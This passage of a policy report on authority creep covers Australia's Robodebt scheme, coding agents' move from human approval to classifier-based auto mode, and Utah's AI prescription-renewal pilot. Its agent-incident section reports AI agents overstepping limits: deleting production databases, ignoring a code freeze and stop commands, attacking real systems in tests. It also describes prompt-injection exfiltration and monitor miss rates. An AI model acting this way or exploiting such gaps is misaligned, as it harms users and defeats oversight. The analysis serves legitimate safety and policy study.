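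In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the Act. In February 2015, a document for ministers said that the scheme would need new legislation. Morrison signed it, agreeing that officials should work on the necessary changes. By 3 March, they had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that didn't mention averaging. The proposal said that no legislation was needed and that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

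Two inquiries differ on how the legal objection disappeared. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed the scheme had fundamentally changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that Mark Withnell, a senior official at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled officials at the other department by telling them the scheme would not use averaging. It cleared Morrison of corrupt conduct, partly because his department had assured him no legislation was needed. The scheme was one of 51 proposals in his portfolio's budget submission, and the ministers considering them relied mainly on summaries.

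Newspapers began reporting plainly wrong debts in December 2016, along with a young man's suicide. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, opened an inquiry. The Department of Social Services then got advice from one of its own lawyers that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort", though the advice cited no statute or court decision. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, officials supplied the 2014 warning but said the scheme had since changed to give people a chance to correct the figures. The scheme had always given them that chance. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official in the department, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

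In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman criticised the online system but concluded that its rules accurately reflected the law. The inquiry could have stopped Robodebt, but its report became one of the main arguments for the scheme, and ministers and officials cited it whenever anyone questioned the scheme's legality.

Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department recalculated those people's debts but kept averaging everyone else's income. If it disagreed with the rulings, it should have referred them to the Department of Social Services, which could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients had little chance of finding and citing them, and each had to win the same argument again.

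In 2018 a tribunal member's ruling relied on a critical article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former member of the tribunal. The ruling reached the Department of Social Services, which asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In August the firm sent draft advice that averaging tax office data in this way was not permissible. The department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it. Some officials concealed the problem, unlike the NASA engineers in Vaughan's account of the normalization of deviance, who documented theirs openly.

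### The court case and the repayments

In 2019 two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court. In the first challenge, *Masterton*, the department again recalculated the debt, this time to zero, hoping to end the case before the court ruled on averaging. But government lawyers suggested consulting the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers. In September the Solicitor-General concluded that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income over the period.

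The government then settled the second case, *Amato*, and the court declared that the averaged data could not prove a debt. On 19 November 2019 the responsible minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts from averaged data alone. By this report's test, the rule on actual income did not hold, because officials had broken it for four years without asking parliament to change it. Recipients who went to court were still able to use the rule to end the scheme.

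The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin. The New Daily (2023) put the settlement at A$1.2 billion, including refunds and cancelled debts. After the Royal Commission exposed what officials knew, the government agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million to settle a second case, *Knox*. About 125,000 people will receive tax-free compensation (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). Parliament passed the necessary law in September 2026 (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026).

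### What Australia has changed since

The government accepted 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. By February 2026 it had carried out several that deal with concealed legal advice, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. Budget proposals must now state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on that question. Agency heads also have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations. These rules would have made it much harder to get Robodebt through Cabinet. But the budget recommendations, as the Royal Commission worded them, cover advice that already exists and don't clearly require officials to ask for any.

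Australia has moved more slowly to regulate automation itself. The Royal Commission recommended considering a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear route to review and published rules and algorithms. It also recommended considering a body to audit such systems. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarised a public consultation that ended in January 2025. In *AI Consumer safety priorities* (July 2026), the ministers Rowland, Wells and colleagues promised to "develop a framework". Researchers at the ADM+S Centre, which studies automated decisions, pointed out that the Royal Commission had recommended this three years earlier.

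Australia therefore still has no general law comparable to the European rules on automated decisions, which the section on current laws covers. From 10 December 2026, a change to its Privacy Act will require organisations to disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. This may help people find out about a system, but it won't limit what the system is allowed to decide.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a stricter bill in September 2026. It would require human oversight and a power to override high-risk decisions, according to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). It would also generally prevent agencies from automating decisions that call for discretion, as OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) explains. That limit might not have stopped Robodebt, since calculating a benefit from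 income involves little discretion. The bill's ban on unlawful automation would have applied, but averaging was already unlawful. Its duties to assess risks and explain decisions would probably have made more difference.

Meanwhile the government removed a human check from aged care assessments. Assessors enter information about older people who need care at home into the Integrated Assessment Tool, and an algorithm classifies each person's needs and priority. Since 1 November 2025 assessors have been unable to override the result. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, the government decided on this before the 2024–25 budget. That means it made the decision within a year of the Royal Commission's report. Aged Care Guide reported that officials did not trial the algorithm before introducing it.

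After months of complaints, the Senate voted in mid-2026 to restore the override, Aged Care Insite reported in *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. According to Egan's *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026), the governing Labor Party opposed the bill, but the minister promised a different form of human intervention. Chaney says the government's remedy covers only results that are "clearly incorrect". If so, an assessor who thinks the algorithm is only probably wrong still can't change the outcome.

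*‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government announced it would resume some of the most severe automated welfare penalties the following week. Officials had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of IT errors and failures to implement social security policy. The employment department says it is making the necessary IT changes and improving staff training, but welfare advocates say the government hasn't shown that it has fixed the unlawful decisions.

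### Whether an unlawful policy counts as creep

Robodebt was arguably an unlawful policy that had little to do with machines gaining authority. People designed the scheme, misled colleagues about it and ignored legal warnings, while the software did what it was programmed to do. The manual version in 2015 also raised debts from tax office data when people didn't respond, so the legal error didn't depend on automation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought that with competent independent legal advice, Cabinet would very likely have approved the scheme only with new legislation, if at all.

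Authority creep includes authority that people grant, and officials granted this system a great deal, though the reply is right that the system took none for itself. A better objection is that the change was not very gradual, since one budget measure removed most of the human checking. Robodebt still resembles creep in Koops's sense, because it was a change in kind that people outside the two departments had little chance to recognise as such. Data matching and averaging already existed, and both the proposal to Cabinet and later ministers falsely presented the scheme as a continuation of existing practice.

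Automation also made the legal error far more harmful. An officer who phoned the employer in the example would have learned that the job lasted 13 fortnights. Officers could check only about 20,000 cases a year, which limited how many people a mistake could affect. The department ended up hiring many temporary staff to answer enquiries about the online system, and the scheme never produced the savings that had justified removing the officers.

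Robodebt used fixed arithmetic, not machine learning. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* notes that automated decisions predate AI and range from simple formulas to learned predictions. Anyone with payslips could check Robodebt's formula, yet it took four years to stop. A learned model would be harder to check. It might estimate fortnightly income more accurately than a flat average, but its output would still be an estimate, and the law required the actual figure. It could also prolong the breach, because fewer obvious mistakes would mean fewer complaints.

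Designers of AI systems also have to decide what happens when nobody responds. Robodebt used averaged income when recipients didn't reply, and because few did, the system made most of the decisions. An AI agent that proceeds unless someone objects would gain authority in the same way whenever its supervisors were too busy to respond. Keeping a person involved helps only if that person can find out the facts and change the result. Robodebt's recipients often didn't have the facts, and the aged care assessors cannot change the result even when they do.

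### The five questions

Only parliament could change the rule on actual income. But officials decided what to tell Cabinet about the need for legislation, and they said none was needed. This avoided a vote the government might have lost, on retrospectively changing the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier.

Inaction worked against recipients at every stage. A person who ignored the letter, or never received it because they had moved, got a debt. When officials left legal advice in draft or didn't appeal a tribunal ruling, the scheme continued.

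Nothing in the software enforced the law. The department could have added a technical limit that stopped the system from raising a debt until someone had entered evidence of income for each fortnight. Before 2015, compliance officers had done much of this checking, and nothing replaced them.

Recipients knew they had a debt, but the notices didn't explain how the system had calculated it, so few could recognise the legal error. Carney returned to this problem in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), which tests whether Australia would now catch a similar scheme. His first question is how citizens would discover that an automated decision might have caused their problem.

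Taxpayers paid for the government's breach of the law, which eventually cost far more than the scheme could have saved in its final years. The two officials whom the National Anti-Corruption Commission found corrupt had already retired. The commission did not refer either for prosecution, because the admissible evidence was too weak and their admissions to the inquiry can't be used in a criminal trial.

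## Coding agents: from approving every command to automatic approval

Australian officials removed most of the human checks on welfare debts in a single budget measure. Coding agents are AI systems that write software by editing files and running commands. Their users began removing the human checks themselves, and developers then automated much of the remaining checking. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user for permission before nearly every step that could change something. By late 2026, new sessions normally started with a second AI model approving or refusing these steps instead.

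Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which benefits when its agents can work for longer but has published a good deal of data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 people each faced a dangerous command and 910 approved it.

### From permission prompts to a classifier

When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, run a shell command or use the network, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. A shell command is a typed instruction that can do almost anything the user can, from listing a folder to erasing one. Anthropic expected users to supervise these commands because most users were developers who could read them. Within weeks it saw approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention when they must approve many requests, nearly all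 of them harmless.

Users could avoid some prompts by writing a standing allow-rule, which lets Claude Code run a certain kind of command without asking. A rule that covers only a code formatter grants very little authority, but allowing every command that starts with "python" lets Claude Code do nearly anything, because a Python program can delete files, send data over the internet or run other commands. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule for shell commands, and Anthropic reported that this share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

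Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules like the one for Python. It does not make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. So either about 48% or about 24% of users had given Claude Code practically unlimited permission to run commands.

A user could also start Claude Code with the option "dangerously skip permissions", which turned off the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) warned against using it outside isolated environments, where a mistake can't reach anything important. Yet by August 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

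Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an optional middle way, first for customers on its Team plan. In this mode a classifier, an AI model that only allows or blocks actions, decides in place of the user. By July all Claude Code users could choose it. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Newer versions of Claude Code also start terminal sessions in auto mode on other plans, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. On 22 October the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.

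Claude Code's authority has grown from recommending actions to deciding on them and carrying them out. In manual mode, it proposes a command and a person decides whether to run it. In auto mode, a second model makes that decision, except for actions that need no check.

People had already handed many smaller choices to coding agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to analyse about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It estimated that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. On average, the agent took around ten actions for each user instruction.

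Anthropic has also expanded Claude's access. The company reports that a year earlier it would have rejected "out of hand" giving Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. Such access is now routine, and Anthropic says it makes its developers more productive.

### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the original design, which sorts actions by how much harm they could do. Claude Code can read and search files without any check. It can also edit files inside the project, because the user can review and undo those changes later. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer that errs towards blocking. If the answer is to block, it examines the action again with step-by-step reasoning.

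The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text of files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic left these out so that neither the agent's explanations nor text on a malicious web page could lead the classifier to approve an action it should block.

Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a software project. The agent finds some on the shared server and tries to delete them. The classifier should block this, because the deletion couldn't be undone and the user's vague request may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The agent then receives the refusal and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

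In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent, trying to be helpful, had gone beyond what the user wanted. The last group is the most realistic, but it is so small that the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

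In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. A request to tidy up a proposed change, for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. This is authority creep on a very small scale, since the classifier treats permission for one action as permission for a more serious one.

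### OpenAI's Codex and its sandbox

OpenAI made a similar change to its coding agent Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gave much the same reasons as Anthropic. Some users switched to a mode with full access, some wrote rules that allowed every command starting with "python", and some approved commands they didn't understand. One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the restrictions off.

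Codex relies more heavily on technical limits. It normally runs commands in a sandbox, where the operating system restricts which files they can change and whether they can reach the network. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes versions for macOS, Linux and Windows, with limits that the user controls. The agent has to request approval to go beyond them. With Auto-review, a separate agent answers that request instead of the user, but the sandbox stays the same (OpenAI, *Auto-review*).

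Trębacz and colleagues illustrate auto-review with 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no review. Each of the other 720 would interrupt the user in manual mode. Auto-review approves 713 of them and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stops to ask a person after the other three.

The same numbers help to explain approval fatigue. Someone who approved all 720 requests without reading them would agree with the reviewing agent 99% of the time. They would get very little feedback that they should read more carefully, and doing so would repeatedly interrupt their work.

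Auto-review refused 90.3% of the artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its task. It doesn't check what an agent does inside the sandbox, and OpenAI warns against relying on it to stop a model that hides its intentions. Trębacz and colleagues would like agents to eventually have the same permissions as employees. They expect this in the "far future", which they note may mean as soon as late 2026.

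Claude Code also has a sandbox, which Anthropic found reduced permission prompts by 84%. But users have to configure it for each new capability, and many tasks need access to things outside it. Anthropic designed auto mode partly for situations without such barriers. The classifier may then be the main limit on the agent, whereas the reviewer in Codex checks requests to act outside a sandbox that is already in place.

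*Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) explains that in August 2026 OpenAI also retired a Codex setting that required a person's approval for every command that would change something, even if the sandbox already restricted it. The setting let security teams combine a technical boundary with human approval.

### What users do as they gain experience

Usage data from before auto mode show people choosing to give up manual approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude Code does between starting on an instruction and stopping.

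Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, with new users checking each step beforehand and experienced users letting the agent work and intervening when something looks wrong. That is plausible, and would mean experienced users haven't given up on oversight. But users in manual mode can stop a bad action by refusing a prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. Anyone who reached 750 sessions within about five months of signing up was also a very heavy user, and may have worked differently from the start.

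Interrupting an agent only helps if someone has time to do it. In one of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues studied, a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

The longest turns in Claude Code nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed near 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models alone probably don't explain it. Anthropic suggests that users were also learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious tasks.

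By August 2026 users were approving 97% of permission prompts, compared with about 93% in Anthropic's earlier accounts, but they rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. The difference suggests that people think harder about the direction of their project than about each command in a long series. It doesn't prove that they missed dangers in the prompts, because most commands are harmless and someone may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

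In a survey of 203 users of coding agents, 61% of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one kind of action without close review, according to CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026). Those reviewers may know exactly what is in the finished program without knowing which files the agent read, or what it sent over the network, while writing it.

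### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's experiment compared human approval directly with the classifier. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

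The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also published the number of commands that only one of the two blocked, so the rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

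The 110 commands that got past both the testers and the classifier would have run under either arrangement. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of the ones it missed. At least in this experiment, an inattentive person is therefore a poor backup for the classifier, because commands that get past one are more likely to get past the other.

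Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's blocking rate stayed flat. Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the dangerous approvals, because testers were already approving about 83% of dangerous commands near the start. They may have arrived with a habit of approving prompts, or they may not have cared much about a test environment.

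That second possibility is the main weakness of the study. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a command had destroyed a database. A developer whose company depends on that database might read more carefully. Anthropic was also testing its own product. The published results cover only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and readers can't tell how often the testers or the classifier would have blocked harmless commands.

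The experiment gives good evidence that the classifier does better than someone clicking through prompts. But oversight had already weakened in that baseline, and the study didn't include people who had reason to read every command. Anthropic conceded in its earlier engineering account that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command.

Evidence from real work also favours auto mode. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. However, users chose their own mode and may have used different modes for different kinds of work, which could explain some of the difference. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm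 in ordinary use.

Anthropic also brought in outside testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial examples, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. All 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode failed, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model using Codex's Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models with their permission checks off. Most of the protection therefore came from the models themselves, so the test shows very little about what the classifier adds.

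### Creep or a justified improvement

One argument for auto mode is that keeping manual approval as the default would have preserved a safeguard that often did little in practice. Users approved nearly every prompt, many had written rules that made prompts irrelevant, and a quarter of sessions had no permission checks at all.

Auto mode also removes some of the agent's authority. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code sets aside allow-rules broad enough to permit any command, such as the one for Python, so the classifier checks those commands. Someone who switches to auto mode after skipping permissions has a more restricted agent than before. Auto mode also lets people concentrate on plans and results, where they seem to exercise more judgement.

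The change was also public. Anthropic announced it a week in advance, published the classifier's error rates, and kept manual approval available through a keyboard shortcut. The company also explained at length why a model should replace the user as reviewer, so the change hardly fits Koops's definition of creep, which requires that a change be unacknowledged.

The argument that this is creep depends on the order of events. In March, Anthropic compared auto mode with skipping all permissions and recommended using it in isolated environments. Its engineers wrote that it was meant for people who would otherwise skip permissions, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort. Five months later it became the default for many people who fitted neither description, and Anthropic compared it instead with an average user clicking through prompts. Each comparison was reasonable at the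 time, but a standard moves in the same way in the worked example about risk allowances, where each version only has to be acceptable compared with the one before it.

Claude Code's design also helped create the poor baseline. The program showed so many approval prompts that people stopped reading them, which then became a reason to remove the prompts. Anthropic's sandbox had already removed most prompts while leaving the remaining decisions to people. The experiment didn't test how well people judge dangerous commands when they see only a few prompts a day, which might have been the fairer comparison.

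Making auto mode the default also applies it to users who have never considered whether to use it. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, saw this as different from his own choice to switch in June, when he accepted responsibility for the result. Anthropic has an interest in these users not objecting. Users at its business customers that adopted auto mode produced about 25% more proposed code changes, and agents that rarely stop are easier to leave running for hours.

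For Claude Code, the case that the change is an improvement seems stronger, because there was already so little real oversight. Careful reviewers are the exception, and they have to notice the change and switch back. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems, but the default doesn't enforce this.

The October extension is harder to justify on the published evidence. Like the Social Security number, auto mode was given a new task because of its record at an old one. Many users of the other Claude apps don't write software and can't easily judge a shell command, so asking them to approve one may achieve nothing. That is a good reason to replace the prompt, but it doesn't show that the classifier is a good replacement. Anthropic says its findings helped it strengthen auto mode across all its products, but also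 that the published data are specific to Claude Code. A classifier that stops an agent from deleting a database may or may not stop it from sending a confidential document to the wrong client.

In September, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* had promised users of the combined product, "You keep the final say." Under manual approval, that could mean refusing an action before it happened. In auto mode, users can still interrupt, change the mode or reject the finished work, but the classifier, not the user, approves or blocks many individual actions.

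### When agents take authority

In the cases so far, people granted the authority by choosing a setting or leaving a default in place, but agents also exceed what people have allowed. Wang and colleagues classified 44 of their 695 incidents as overextended delegation, and in 28 of those the agent was working with a high degree of autonomy. Most of the others involved access to information. For example, Microsoft's Copilot assistant kept returning content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private.

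Wang and colleagues also describe four ways an approval step can fail: the agent skips it, the step is missing for the one action that matters, the agent inherits the approval rights of the person the step was meant to protect, or people approve everything out of habit. A classifier mainly addresses the last problem.

Amazon's agent Kiro caused an outage in China after it inherited an engineer's access, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off. According to Wang and colleagues, this was at least the second such disruption within months, and Amazon tightened its review requirements only afterwards. By this report's test, the two-person rule did not hold, although nobody had decided to abolish it.

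The nine-second deletion had a similar cause. An access token, a kind of digital key, had been issued for managing internet domains, but nobody had noticed that it also allowed its holder to delete production data. The agent that found the token exceeded its task by using it, but the token did permit the deletion. Limiting each agent to the access its current task needs would have made both incidents much less likely. The section on current laws and proposals discusses this idea.

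The Replit agent that deleted a founder's database broke a rule that existed only in its instructions. The founder had repeated the rule, and the agent later reported having acted "without permission during an active code and action freeze", so the instruction had reached it but did not prevent the deletion. Removing the agent's write access to the database during the freeze would have enforced the rule even if the agent ignored its instructions.

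Telling an agent to stop can also fail. A director of AI alignment at Meta saw an agent deleting emails from her inbox and repeatedly told it to stop, using her phone. It continued until she reached her computer and ended the process. By then it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In Anthropic's cases, the models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

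Unlike the agent in the Replit incident, which broke a true prohibition, the models in these tests received a false reassurance that gave them a reason to treat real targets as harmless. Even a model that follows instructions perfectly can cause damage if the instructions are based on false information, so training models to be more obedient would not fully solve this problem. Disconnecting the network would have protected the real targets whether or not the models believed what they were told.

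In a security exercise that Anthropic ran in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a malicious prompt into Claude Code. Among routine steps, the prompt asked the agent to copy credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that looks for the user's consent would have been little help, because the request came from the user. Blocking outside addresses and keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would have stopped the theft.

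But an agent that can reach only permitted addresses can still leak data. Anthropic's office-work agent, Cowork, could send data only to approved destinations, which included Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could give Claude an attacker's key for that service, and Claude then uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The widely used isolation software worked as intended, but a filter that Anthropic had built itself failed. Anthropic changed the system to accept only the current session's key.

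Developers can also move a technical boundary for convenience. Cowork originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps programs away from the real one. Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the part that directs the agent out of the virtual machine and let only code run inside it. Anthropic says this had minimal effect on security, and it may well be right, but the company could make this decision alone.

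### The five questions

Anthropic and OpenAI can change a default by updating their products, which is far easier than amending Germany's toll law. Individual users can loosen or tighten the settings themselves. An organisation's administrators can lock everyone into one mode or turn auto mode off, which employees can't undo just by changing their own settings.

In manual mode, an unanswered prompt stops the agent, but in auto mode the agent continues unless the classifier blocks an action, so a user who does nothing now lets it proceed. Doing nothing could also select the mode, since a user who had set no default and ignored the announcement got auto mode. Robodebt similarly proceeded when a welfare recipient didn't respond, although changing a setting in Claude Code is much easier than finding old payslips was for those recipients.

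The classifier is a stronger limit than a written instruction, because the agent can't run a blocked action just by giving its instructions less weight, but it is weaker than withholding access, because it sometimes misjudges. Some limits in Claude Code are firmer. According to Anthropic, a rule that denies a particular tool applies in every mode, even when the user has bypassed permissions. The program also asks before certain deletions of critical folders, though people who bypass permissions can turn that prompt off.

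Users often find out about a violation only from its results. The founder who used Replit learned of the deletion after it had happened. CodeReport Global points out that reviewing the finished code won't reveal every command an agent ran or every file it read outside the project. The companies that build the agents can see patterns across many sessions, but outsiders depend on what those companies publish and on press reports of incidents.

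When the classifier refuses an agent's action, the agent usually loses only one attempt, and repeated refusals bring a person back into the session. When the classifier lets a harmful action through, the harm falls on users and on people with no connection to the agent, such as the customers who lost an Amazon service for thirteen hours after an agent took it offline.

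## Medical AI: permission by approved use, by list and by expiry date

Anthropic could let a classifier approve commands by updating its own product. In the United States, the maker of a medical device usually needs the government's permission for a change that large, although since 2022 federal law has let makers get permission in advance for a list of future changes. Utah used a contract to set limits in advance for a pilot that the state announced in January 2026, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for a fixed list of drugs. Doctors review the system's work less as the pilot proceeds, and the contract has an end date.

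Seven months into the partnership, Doctronic's system still handled only prescription renewals, and doctors approved each one. But by then Utah's legislature had let such pilots run longer. In October 2026 the state also approved a pilot in which another company's AI issues first-time prescriptions, which Doctronic's contract forbids its own system from doing.

### Intended use and changes agreed in advance

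The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device for an intended use, meaning what the maker offers it for. The maker has to apply again before making a major change to that use, or a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. (The section on current laws covers the European rule on changed purposes.)

Developers improve a machine learning model by retraining it, and each new version might need its own application to the FDA. In December 2022 Congress therefore gave the agency explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. In the plan, the maker lists the modifications it expects to make and describes how it will develop and test each one, including the results a new version must achieve. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. If a listed change passes its tests,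 the maker can release it without a new application. Changes outside the plan follow the ordinary rules, so a significant one needs a new application.

Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, was an early device with such a plan. The software guides the user in moving an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. In one study, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used it to scan 240 patients, and cardiologists judged nearly all the scans good enough to assess the heart's main pumping chamber. A plan for software like this might list retraining on images from more kinds of patients, and require the new version to do at least as well as the old one on a fixed set of scans. The maker would have to apply again if it wanted the software to diagnose a faulty valve as well.

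The 2022 law also deals with moving baselines. Many devices reach the market because their makers show they are substantially equivalent to an older device. The new device can serve as the comparison for the next one, so the standard can drift, as it did in the earlier example of an organisation that allowed 5% more risk with every change. Under the 2022 law, only the version that the FDA originally authorised can serve as the comparison, not one that the maker has since changed under a plan.

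But intended use binds the maker much more than the doctor. Federal law generally leaves doctors free to use a legally sold device for another purpose when treating their own patients. A hospital could therefore put a system to new uses without anyone asking the FDA.

### Which software counts as a device

None of this applies to software that isn't legally a device. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software for health professionals, if the professionals can review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on them. This exempt software is on the rung of the ladder where software recommends and a person actually makes the decision.

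In 2022 guidance, the FDA read this narrowly and generally treated software that gave one specific recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a device. In January 2026 it relaxed that position, saying it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. Under the old position, a developer could avoid regulation by adding inferior options to a list. But a busy doctor who sees one answer, and finds it right nearly every time, may stop checking it, much as users of coding agents did. The new policy lets more software gain that trust without an FDA review, and the FDA adopted it without a vote in Congress.

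The FDA also loosened its policy on wellness products that month. In July 2025 it had warned WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device. WHOOP openly disagreed and kept offering the feature. The revised policy lets some products that estimate blood pressure count as wellness products. By this report's test, the limit gave way, because WHOOP had crossed it before the FDA changed it.

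Doctronic's system would be hard to fit into the decision-support exemption because it deals directly with patients. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. A state can't waive federal law, so the pilot depends on the FDA not intervening.

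### What Utah agreed with Doctronic

In 2024 Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can suspend particular state rules while a company tests an AI product. The office's terms for Doctronic are in its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the title. The state's licensing division promised not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed medical practice as long as Doctronic followed the agreement.

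A patient first proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If it finds a renewal appropriate, it can send one for 30, 60 or 90 days to a pharmacy; otherwise it refers the case to a doctor. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a note by the law firm Dinsmore, gives the price as $4.

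The agreement lists 192 drugs, from vitamin E to blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, and the system may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The Office later said the list also excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

Doctors' review shrinks in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors check every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Some accounts describe a stricter rule. Dinsmore, for example, reports that doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, which would mean 2,250 renewals across the list's nine classes. Under the signed text, the first 250 patients average about 1.3 for each of the 192 drugs, so the first phase may end before doctors have checked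 any renewals of some uncommon drugs.

Even for common drugs, 250 cases are too few to rule out rare mistakes. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among them, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%. The agreement specifies what Doctronic must measure but sets no pass mark. For Utah's second pilot, which covers psychiatric renewals, the Utah Department of Commerce does set pass marks, requiring over 98% agreement with doctors on the first 250 requests and over 99% on the next 1,000.

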